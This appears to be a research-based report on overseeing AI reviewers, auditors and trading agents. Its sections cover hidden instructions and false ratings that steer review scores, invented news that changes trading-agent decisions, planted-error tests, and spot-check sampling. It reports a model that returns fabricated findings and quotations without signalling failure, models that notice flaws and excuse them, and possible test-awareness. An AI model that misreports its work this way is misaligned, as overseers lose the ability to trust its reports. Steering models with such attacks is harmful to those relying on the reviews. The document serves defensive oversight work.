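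An editor can spot such a mismatch without knowing whether the paper is sound. A score is supposed to follow from the reasons in the review. If a review raises doubts about whether the data are real but the score is "accept", the score came from something else. A hidden instruction might have changed the score but not the criticism, or the model might simply have failed to connect the two, as seems to have happened here. In either case, the editor shouldn't rely on the score. The check also takes little work. Jiang and colleagues had another model decide whether each review raised an integrity concern, and a journal could automatically compare that answer with the score.

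Looking for a mismatch between a review's concerns and its score would miss most bad papers. Multiplying the two rates for o3 shows that only about 8% to 15% of the fabricated papers received both a concern and an accepting score. A careful author can also avoid the mismatch. In an example from Li and colleagues, a reworded abstract led to more praise, fewer criticisms and a higher score, so the text and the score still matched. The detailed hidden outlines that Lin found would have a similar effect, because the weaknesses they include are small and easily fixed.

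Telling the reviewer to check for fabrication did not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues required this check in every review of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers that deserved them, but the additional warnings did not make the scores stricter overall.

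The warnings are also too common to act on without other evidence. With the explicit check, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. If 20 of a journal's 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 would flag about 16 of them and about 440 honest papers. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with an integrity flag need a senior reviewer's approval before acceptance, and that the flag not be treated as an accusation.

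### Following a false analyst rating

In finance, a report's conclusion can influence a model the way a claim of earlier approval influences a code reviewer. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies. Each report opens with the analyst's rating of the stock as bullish (likely to rise), neutral or bearish (likely to fall), followed by several pages of analysis. Models rated the stock after reading each report with its original rating, with no rating, and with a false rating.

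Hu and Zhao say that the models agreed with the false rating about 30% of the time on average, though the results they list for individual models average about 38%. GPT-5 agreed 33.5% of the time. Some of this agreement would be coincidence, but a model can match the false rating by coincidence only if it would have disagreed with the analyst's real rating anyway. Its disagreement rate when shown no rating is therefore the most that coincidence could explain.

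| Model | Disagreed with the analyst, rating removed | Agreed with the false rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 12.6% | 33.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 12.4% | 11.5% |

For GPT-5, the false opening sentence therefore changed the rating in at least 21% of the reports, even though the analysis below it was the same. There is no sign that it affected Gemma 7B's ratings. Without the version with no rating, a tester might have concluded that the false rating influenced every model at least some of the time.

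The experiment shows that models defer to analysts but provides little evidence on whether this does harm. When Hu and Zhao compared ratings with how the stocks later performed, the analysts were right about 33% of the time, and so were most models that had seen the analysts' ratings. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time. Removing sentences with strongly opinionated words raised accuracy by two to four percentage points for most of the open models and by half a point for GPT-5, but no model reached 40%.

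### Altered headlines and invented news

A trading agent is a program in which a language model reads market data and news and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes an experiment in which researchers tried to change these decisions by altering one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. Like a hidden instruction, this manipulation leaves odd characters that a scan can find.

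False news in ordinary language leaves no such trace. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to real Bitcoin news, such as altering a number or a cause, and fed the altered news to an agent over 60 trading days in 2023. Of the news items the agent retrieved, 69% were false, and 16 of its 60 decisions changed (26.67%). (The survey instead describes the 69% as the share of false items that reached a decision.) Another method raised the share of false items retrieved to 73% but changed only nine decisions. Overseers therefore can't tell how much false news affects an agent's decisions just by counting the false items that reach it.

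When the agent also received a summary of recent price history, the false share of its news fell to 41.66% and the share of decisions the attack changed fell to 18.33%. That is only five fewer changed decisions, too small a difference to say much about how well the defence works. Besides planting false news, the attack added text to the agent's own instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without that text, it changed 14 decisions, which is closer to what an outsider who could only publish false stories would achieve.

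In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested an attacker who could only post content. Across 15 US stocks, invented news changed 62% of the decisions of an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, while injected instructions changed only 14%. Without any added text, the agent made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs, so random variation doesn't explain the result. Wang and Saxena argue that the agent ignores an order to abandon its task but accepts false news because its task is to use news. A system that passes a test for prompt injection may therefore still be easy to mislead with false evidence.

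A false report's signs of credibility mattered more than its claim. One report worked every time on the stock tested, but never worked when either its named source or its urgent tone was removed. Using a stronger model only partly protected against false reports. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials with five of the most effective ones, about the same as GPT-4o.

A test that marks false news as adversarial can miss a model's susceptibility to it. Wang and Saxena marked the false item this way in most runs. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every marked item but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same content appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed.

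### Why no filter can judge news by its text alone

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter meant to block false news can't catch convincing fakes if it has only the text. Suppose a company announces on Tuesday that its finance chief has resigned, and someone had posted the same sentence falsely about another company on Monday. The two reports can have the same structure, vocabulary and tone, because the difference between them is whether the resignation happened, which the filter can't check from the text.

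A filter that can't distinguish false reports from true ones can raise its detection rate only by raising its false-alarm rate by a similar amount. More generally, the gap between the two rates can't be larger than the difference between true and false reports in the features the filter uses. Training a better filter helps only if such a difference exists, and someone who writes false news has a strong incentive to remove it. Liu and colleagues did this by keeping only items that a detector was unlikely to flag.

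Some false news can be detected even if this argument holds, since a careless fake may misspell the company's name or contradict itself. Wang and Saxena offer only indirect evidence of how closely good fakes resemble real breaking news: the signs of credibility that made their reports effective are also common in genuine ones. The argument also applies only to a filter that judges one item at a time. An overseer can avoid the problem by checking where the item came from, looking for confirmation from an independent source, or limiting how much one unconfirmed report can change a decision. Several accounts repeating the same story don't count as independent sources.

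In one arrangement Wang and Saxena tested, three AI analysts separately assessed the company's finances, its price movements and the mood of the news, and another model combined their views before the agent traded. False news changed 9% of decisions under this arrangement, compared with 75% for a single agent in the same test. When the three analysts debated each other instead, false news changed 74% of decisions, because the analysts tended to agree on the false story after discussing it.

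### What carries over to auditing

None of these experiments tested an AI auditor, so their percentages are not estimates for one. A trading agent has to guess what a price will do, often within seconds, and a small push can change "hold" to "buy". The researchers counted any changed decision as a success, whether or not it was worse. An audit finding concerns something that has already happened, such as whether the company had earned the revenue by the end of the year, and the auditor has weeks to find out.

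The extra time makes the defences more practical. A trader who waits for confirmation can miss the whole opportunity, but auditors already write to banks and customers to confirm balances, and a false alarm usually wastes some hours of their work. They can also compare a claim with the ledger, the contract and the delivery records. However, a management team with a motive to mislead an auditor is in a stronger position than someone who can only post a rumour, because it produces much of the evidence and can make several documents agree.

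The limit on judging by text does carry over to auditing. A forged delivery note can look exactly like a real one, so an AI auditor that only reads documents has the same problem as the news filter, and someone has to confirm the delivery with the customer or the carrier. A record of which documents each finding relied on shows what to confirm.

The design of *Fin-Bias* would also work for auditing, and would suit it better than stock ratings because the right answer can be known. An audit firm could take old files for which it has since established whether revenue was booked too early. It would give the AI auditor the same ledger entries and contracts three times, once with management's real explanation, once with no explanation, and once with a false note saying that last year's auditors had cleared the matter. The test should also include files with properly booked revenue, just as a test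 of a code reviewer should include repaired code.

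## Planting known errors to measure what an AI reviewer misses

A matched-pair test can't reveal a flaw that the reviewer misses under every framing. An overseer can measure how much the reviewer misses by adding known errors (*planted errors*) to test material and counting how many it reports. The share it doesn't report is its *miss rate*. This test measures how well the reviewer performs when nobody is trying to influence it, so it doesn't detect steering, but it does show which kinds of error someone could most easily get past the reviewer.

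### How a planted-error test works

1. Choose the types of error and how severe they should be, based on the mistakes that would do the most harm.
2. Insert the errors into real material and leave everything else unchanged. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used papers that had recently passed peer review. Such papers are less likely to contain serious errors of their own, and a model is less likely to remember the original text from its training.
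3. Keep a clean copy of each document and have the AI review that too, to count false alarms.
4. Check whether the reviewer found the planted error itself.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counts a planted error as found only if a comment quotes the altered passage and explains the same error. Without such a rule, a reviewer gets credit for lucky guesses, as when the code reviewers flagged vulnerable files for unrelated reasons.

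The planted errors also need checking. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model write theirs, then examined 40 by hand. They judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors, and five ambiguous. The best system they tested found 71.6% of the planted errors. If those 40 were representative and the system missed every doubtful error in the full set, it found about 87% of the real ones (71.6 ÷ 82.5). Doubtful planted errors can therefore make a reviewer look considerably worse than it is.

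### What twelve reviewers found in 30 papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. There were four types of error, affecting citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as consistency, and each error was subtle, clear or blatant. One subtle numerical error changed 0.34 to 0.35 in an abstract, while a blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140. Each paper had a clean copy and three altered copies, which normally contained one error of each type.

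Three language models decided by majority vote whether a review had found each error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions, all on a single paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models counted an error as found and the researcher disagreed, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

The table shows detection rates for eight of the twelve reviewers. "Short" means a one-sentence request for a referee report, and "long" means detailed instructions of nearly 6,000 words. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines models from three companies with separate checks for each type of error.

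| Reviewer | Citations, astrophysics | Numbers, astrophysics | Mathematics, astrophysics | General, astrophysics | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5, short | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
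| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, long | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to find. A reviewer that reliably catches wrong totals may still accept a false description of another paper's findings, and its overall score would not show the difference.

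Two small open models did far worse than any in the table. Training on about 79,000 machine learning conference reviews evidently didn't teach one of them, OpenReviewer-8B, to find errors. It found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning.

The next table shows how detection changed with severity, averaged over the reviewers other than those two.

| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
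|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

Blatant errors were always easiest to find, but subtle general errors were easier to find than clear ones. The subtle ones were mostly slips such as typos, while the clear ones included claims citing evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. A dishonest author is much more likely to write such a claim on purpose than to plant a typo.

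### How the model, the instructions and the tools changed the results

The choice of model mattered most. With the same short request, the best and worst of the three models differed by 49 percentage points in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. The long instructions helped the weaker models most and made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 in astrophysics.

A 471-word version of the instructions that listed the four kinds of error, with examples, produced much of the improvement. With this short version, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics, statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's 70.6%. But 17% of the problems it reported in clean astrophysics papers were false, compared with 3% with the long instructions.

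Running code helped Claude Code find errors, but it didn't always run any. With the long instructions, it wrote Python scripts to check figures in the astrophysics papers and found more numerical and mathematical errors than the same model without tools. With the short request, it had the same tools but wrote no scripts, and it found fewer errors than the model alone. An overseer who uses a reviewer with tools should therefore check the logs to see whether it uses them.

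Claude Code also never downloaded cited papers, although it could have, while Skepthical has to retrieve a cited paper before judging a claim about it. This probably explains much of Skepthical's lead on citations in astrophysics. The lead disappeared in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better and an informed reader could reject more of the planted citation errors from memory. Forced retrieval is therefore most useful in fields the model hasn't learned well.

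Even a mandatory check covers only the claims the system selects for it. Most of the errors that Skepthical's citation check missed were in claims it had never selected. Its mathematics check, which uses algebra software, identified only seven of the 31 mathematical errors Skepthical found in astrophysics papers. A general reading of the papers caught most of the rest.

### What clean copies show

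Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of a reviewer's flags on clean papers that were false. This can be much lower than the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean papers that get at least one false flag. For Skepthical, three of the 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers were false, or 2.8%. Those three flags could have been on three different papers, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

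The share of flags that are false can also rise when the reviewer raises fewer false flags. In machine learning, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to nine and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. An overseer who wants to know how often honest work will be wrongly flagged should count clean documents with at least one false flag.

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on compiled programs, in which the original source code is no longer readable. Some of the programs contained a planted backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. Across the models tested, 28% of the reviews of clean programs reported a problem that didn't exist. At rates like these, a firm that checked 1,000 programs, five of them with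 backdoors, would find two or three of the five and raise about 279 false alarms.

### Errors that leave nothing to point at

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in the first version of the test, so Litvak made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed a sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure, which readers need to judge the result.

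The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak removed a paper's information about registering the study in advance and its statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these, the authors could have tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked, but no system flagged the missing information.

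A reviewer that misses omissions leaves a serious gap in a defence against steering, because leaving something out is an obvious way to hide it. A company could conceal a side agreement with a customer by leaving it out of the file, without falsifying the contract. Litvak didn't test a checklist of what every file must contain, but one might help, because the reviewer would no longer have to notice on its own that something is missing.

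The scores also favor systems that comment a lot. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and Reviewer3 made 125 to find 30. Litvak had no count of false alarms and didn't check every planted error by hand, so the benchmark is better evidence of what the systems missed than of which system is best.

### Noticing a flaw and excusing it

A reviewer can also notice an altered detail and misjudge what it means. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,858 pairs of experiment plans. In each pair, one plan comes from a published machine-learning paper, and the other is the same plan with a change to the method that undermines what the experiment could prove. The change typically affects about 2% of the text. It might, for example, give one method more tuning than its rival or let test data leak into training.

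Models had to choose the sounder of two plans twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Real reviewers rarely have a sound version to compare against, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each plan separately. Opus 5 gave the sound plan the higher score in only 68.8% of a sample of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

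Models often named the flaw and then excused it. They accepted the flawed plan's justification, treated a common practice as a valid one, or credited a plan for disclosing the step that made it unsound. Sometimes a model criticized a choice when it saw the plans in one order and praised the same choice in the other order. Grabowski and colleagues saw something similar when Claude Opus 4.6 examined a network program. It found the planted code that ran an attacker's commands, assumed it was one of the program's normal functions, and moved on without checking where the commands came from.

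Excuses of this kind make framing more dangerous, because an author who wants a flaw to pass can present it as a deliberate choice and supply a justification that the reviewer may repeat. An overseer who reads only the verdict won't know that the reviewer saw the problem, so it is worth asking the reviewer to list everything it considered and dismissed, with its reasons.

### Misleading accounts from real enforcement cases

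*Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) uses 5,940 passages from company disclosures with contradictions of 11 types, mostly inserted through small edits. But accounts written to deceive often contain no contradiction. For example, the figures may agree with one another while management gives a false reason for them.

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used real cases in which the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had taken action over a company's accounts. In one task, models read passages in which management discussed the company's results and decided whether each was misleading. All 294 passages were misleading, but GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% of them, and the best model, a version of the open model Qwen3, flagged 24.5%.

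The models saw only the passage and often had no way to tell whether it was true, so these figures don't mean that an AI auditor would miss 96% of frauds. Calling such a passage "not misleading" may be a reasonable guess when most companies' statements are honest. The result mainly shows that a model's approval of management's explanation shouldn't reassure an auditor who gave it nothing else to check.

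The lack of honest cases also makes the benchmark's best scores nearly meaningless. In another task, models judged whether management had given the right reason for a change in results. Management's reason was wrong in all 34 cases, so the several models that scored 100% did no better than a program that always answered "misleading". The third task, sorting descriptions of misconduct into five categories, is more informative. GPT-5.5 got 52.2% right, while always choosing the most common category would have scored about 37%.

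### A reviewer that invents its findings

*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, September 2026) reported a test in which the AI's findings were false. The researchers planted typos, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found three of six in single documents (50%), 18 of 30 in small batches (60%), and four of 144 in what they call large batches (2.8%).

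In the large batches, the model returned complete tables with page numbers, quotations and reasons, but filled them with errors that weren't in any of the papers, with no indication that it had failed. The invented errors resembled the planted phrases. For example, one planted phrase was "dolphin choir", and the model reported a "telepathic squirrel".

Batch size alone is unlikely to explain the collapse, though Parekh and colleagues attribute it to scale. The model found 15 of 21 planted errors in a small batch of seven documents, and the large batches had only eight each. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have failed to open the documents, which were supplied as web links. The experiment used one model and ran each condition once.

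An overseer can catch invented quotations with a simple program that searches the document for every passage the reviewer quotes and rejects any finding whose quotation isn't there. This doesn't help when a reviewer invents reasons to approve something without quoting anything. To catch that, an overseer could plant one easy error in every batch, because a reviewer that misses it may not have read the documents at all.

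### Estimating the miss rate from a small test

Suppose an audit firm plants 20 errors in old files and its AI auditor misses three. The estimated miss rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, but another 20 errors would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which Parekh and colleagues also use, works for small tests. If *n* is the number of planted errors, *p* is the share missed and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

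(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Planted errors | Missed | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 200 | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

The first row is the single-document result of Parekh and colleagues, which either a good reviewer or a very bad one could have produced. The second shows that a reviewer that catches all 20 planted errors could still have a miss rate of 16%. The firm should also calculate the rate separately for each type of error, because a reviewer with an average miss rate of 15% could catch almost every arithmetic slip but miss many omissions. Calculating separate rates takes a larger test.

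The formula assumes the reviewer finds or misses each error independently. In the single-document test, the model found all three errors in one paper and none in the other, so the six errors gave little more information than two would have. When a reviewer tends to find or miss errors in the same document together, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. To allow for this, Zubeldia and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole papers.

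The firm can then estimate how many real errors the AI auditor missed. Suppose the auditor has reported 40 misstatements in current files and people have confirmed them all. If it misses 15%, those 40 are 85% of the total, so there were about 47 and it missed about seven. The ends of the interval give a range of two to 22 missed misstatements. But this calculation works only if the real misstatements are as easy to find as the planted ones.

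### Why deliberate errors are harder to find

People who plant errors for a test usually choose them without regard to the reviewer's weaknesses, but someone trying to deceive the reviewer looks for those weaknesses. A 15% miss rate on planted errors can therefore understate the chance that a deceptive error gets through. If the reviewer always misses certain kinds of error, an author who knows which ones can succeed every time. These gaps may persist when the review is repeated. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the same papers three times, the repeats found no additional errors.

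A planted-error test without persuasive framing would have given a detection rate of 88% for the code-review pipelines that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested, even though adaptive framing got all but one of the same flaws through.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to catch in other ways. Grabowski and colleagues say a skilled person could have spotted their backdoors relatively easily. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors written by a language model may be the kind that language models notice. An overseer should therefore treat the detection rate from an ordinary planted-error test as an optimistic estimate of how often the reviewer would catch deliberate errors.

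Keeping only the planted errors that good models miss makes a test harder, but the models will have been right to ignore some of them. When people reviewed a sample of the pairs in *Tampered ML*, they judged 93% to be valid among those that at least two of three strong models had solved, but only 66% among those that all three had failed. The hardest items in a test therefore need the most checking by people.

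A reviewer might also recognize that it is being tested and look harder than usual. None of these experiments measured how often this happens, but when Ebadian and colleagues told two models that one of the plans contained a flaw, the models chose the sound plan more often. An odd phrase in a file, or a request to "find the planted errors", could give a model the same information.

To reduce this risk, an overseer can mix test files with ordinary work, use the same instructions for both, and avoid repeating the same error. The planted errors should stay secret because the people under review and the developers of future models could learn from a published set. The overseer also needs a private list of the test files so that someone can withdraw them before a planted flaw reaches a running program or signed accounts.

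## Spot-checking verdicts and how well people do it

Planted errors show what an AI reviewer misses in a test. To look for steering in live work, an overseer can have people recheck some of the verdicts. These checkers go back to the code, paper or accounts and reach their own conclusions. How well this works depends on how many of the steered verdicts they recheck and how often they notice something is wrong.

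### The chance of catching at least one

The firm in the earlier example receives 1,000 verdicts a week, five of them steered. Suppose it checks 100 at random and its checkers never make mistakes. Each steered verdict then has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the firm has about a 41% chance of catching at least one.

If *N* is the number of verdicts, *k* the number steered and *n* the number rechecked, the chance of catching at least one is about:

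1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ

For a 95% chance, the part after the first minus sign has to equal 0.05. The fifth root of 0.05 is 0.549, so *n*/*N* has to be 0.451, which means the firm must recheck about 450 of its 1,000 verdicts.

Real checkers miss things. Let *s* be the share of steered verdicts that a checker finds among those they recheck. The firm now catches a steered verdict only if it selects that verdict and the checker also finds the problem, which has a probability of *s* × *n*/*N*. The formula becomes:

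1 − (1 − *sn*/*N*)ᵏ

If checkers find half of the steered verdicts they see, the firm must recheck about 900 for the same 95% chance. If they find one in five, rechecking all 1,000 gives only a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵).

| Verdicts rechecked | Every recheck is right | Rechecks find half | Rechecks find one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| 100 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
| 450 | 95% | 72% | 38% |
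| 900 | over 99.9% | 95% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 97% | 67% |

Catching one steered verdict is much easier than catching them all. Even with 450 perfect rechecks, the firm would find only two or three of the five on average. The first discovery is valuable mainly because it gives the firm a reason to check everything else from the same source.

Sampling also works better against a long campaign than a single attempt. If someone steers five verdicts every week, and the firm rechecks 100 a week with checkers who catch half of the steered verdicts they review, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one within 12 weeks. If someone steers only one verdict, the chance is 5%.

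The second formula assumes that the checkers' misses are unrelated, which is optimistic. Someone who has found a trick that works will probably use it again, and a checker who falls for it once may fall for it every time. In the extreme case, the checkers find either all five steered verdicts or none. With *s* at one in five, rechecking everything would then give a 20% chance of catching at least one, instead of 67%. Giving parts of the sample to checkers who work in different ways should reduce this problem.

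### What auditors' sample sizes assume

Financial auditors also check samples, but theirs are often much smaller. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives an example of an auditor testing whether staff follow a control, which could be a rule that each payment needs approval. The auditor can accept a failure rate of up to 5%. If a sample of 60 items contains no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If 5% of all items failed, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

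In *discovery sampling*, auditors choose a sample large enough that they would probably see at least one bad item if the rate of bad items had reached an unacceptable level. For a large population, the sample size is the logarithm of the accepted chance of seeing no bad items, divided by the logarithm of the share of good items at that rate.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same calculation for a proposed check on AI companies, in which auditors ask staff to explain work that AI did for them. If staff would fail 25% of these audits, 17 audits give a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they would fail 5%, it takes 90 audits. The same formula gives 919 for the firm's rate of 0.5%.

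The auditor's 60 items would therefore give the firm a 27% chance of catching a steered verdict, even with perfect checkers. The auditor can accept a 5% failure rate partly because a broken control often does no harm. A payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. But a single steered verdict on the payment program could do so much harm that no failure rate would be tolerable.

The PCAOB also notes that population size has virtually no effect on sample size. This is true for large populations if the rate of false approvals stays the same, but someone who needs five false approvals needs five whether the firm receives 1,000 verdicts or 10,000. With 10,000, the firm would have to recheck about 4,500 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five.

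Auditors also distinguish the risk of drawing an unlucky sample from *nonsampling risk*, which includes the risk that an auditor looks at a misstatement and doesn't recognize it. The PCAOB warns that this can happen even when an auditor examines every item. But it says good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible, and its model for setting sample sizes assumes that they have, which means assuming that *s* is close to 1. That assumption is poor when someone has designed the material to get past the checker.

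An auditor can't find unrecorded purchases by sampling the recorded ones, so the PCAOB advises sampling from a source that would include them, such as later payments. Similarly, a firm that samples from its list of AI verdicts will never find a change that went live without a verdict, for instance because the AI refused to finish its review. The firm should sample from the list of changes that reached the running program.

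The PCAOB also says that finding fraud calls for a broader inquiry than finding an error. An auditor who samples 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements can multiply by 20 to estimate a total of $60,000. Finding one steered verdict in a sample of 50 from 1,000 would be weak evidence that there are 20 in all, because one person may be responsible for all the steered verdicts. It would make more sense to check that person's other submissions.

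### Choosing which verdicts to recheck

The firm can get more from its rechecks by choosing which verdicts to recheck. If it is worried only about false approvals and 800 of its 1,000 verdicts are "safe", it can draw its rechecks from those 800 alone. It then needs about 360 perfect rechecks instead of 450, but it won't find any good change that someone steered the AI into rejecting.

It can also divide the verdicts by author or source and take some from each group, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. This can include at least one change from every contributor, whereas a simple random sample of 10% would miss a contributor with three changes about 73% of the time.

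Another option is to make higher-stakes verdicts more likely to be checked. Auditors do this with *monetary-unit sampling*, which treats every dollar in the accounts as a separate item. The auditor picks dollars at a fixed interval from a random starting point and examines the invoice or balance that contains each one.

Suppose the firm's 1,000 changes affect code that handles $50 million in payments. The firm picks every 500,000th dollar and rechecks the change that dollar falls in, which makes at most 100 rechecks. A change that affects $500,000 or more is certain to be picked, and one that affects $250,000 has a 50% chance. If all five steered verdicts are on $250,000 changes and checkers catch half of the steered verdicts they recheck, the firm has about a 76% chance of catching at least one. If it chose 100 changes at random instead, the chance would be about 23%. Because the method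 relies on recorded amounts, it works badly if someone hides the flaw in a change that seems to affect no money.

Rechecking only the verdicts that show warning signs can save even more work. The check in the earlier example flagged about 24 verdicts a week, four of them steered. If people recheck those 24 and have a 50% chance of spotting each steered one, they have a 94% chance of catching at least one. Random sampling would take almost 900 rechecks to reach the same chance. This advantage lasts only until the people steering verdicts learn what triggers the check.

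The same is true of any selection rule that outsiders can guess. In the next table, 50 of the firm's 1,000 changes affect the payment code, and checkers again recognize half of the steered verdicts they check. The percentages are the chances of catching at least one of five steered verdicts.

| Verdicts the firm rechecks | If all five are on payment code | If all five are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
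| 100 at random | 23% | 23% |
| All 50 on payment code | 97% | 0% |
| All 50 on payment code, plus 50 others at random | 97% | 12% |

Someone who knows that the firm rechecks only payment code can put the flaw somewhere else without risk. The 50 random rechecks remove that certainty, although 12% is still a small chance. The PCAOB's standard is similar. Auditors individually examine the items for which they can't accept any sampling risk, then sample from the rest so that every item has a chance of being selected.

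Random rechecks are also useful because a firm that rechecks only verdicts with warning signs will never learn how many steered verdicts lack them, and it may mistake fewer warnings for less steering. Bodkin and colleagues recommend using signs of risk to choose cases when failures are rare, but keeping a random or stratified portion so that auditors can follow trends. They let auditors drop a case after a first look unless it belongs to that portion. Without this exception, the random sample would gradually become a sample of whatever the auditors found suspicious.

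The rechecks should also come without warning. Bodkin and colleagues propose telling staff that their work has been chosen only after the auditors have finished preparing, and holding the meeting too soon afterward for staff to learn what they should already have known. A firm checking AI verdicts can pick cases at random after the AI has finished, so that the selection can't affect what the author submits or how the AI reviews it. The firm should also save an exact copy of what the AI read. Otherwise, an author could remove a hidden instruction before the checker opened the file.

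### How often people notice a wrong AI answer

The value of *s* depends partly on *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In several recent experiments, researchers deliberately gave people wrong AI answers and measured their responses.

The largest of these, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against the company-report tables they supposedly came from. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and made some wrong. The workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a valid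 figure, even though those rules were on the screen.

These were ordinary errors, and someone steering a verdict would favour errors that people can't spot without understanding the material. The experiment had no group that checked figures without an AI label, so it doesn't show how many of the misses were due to automation bias. Some of the tables may have been hard to check.

Professionals are also vulnerable. A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o, while the rest could consult advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

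The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages seem to include the three cases with sound advice. If so, the harm in the three cases with flawed advice was larger than the overall difference. Because the trial had no group without access to AI, it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

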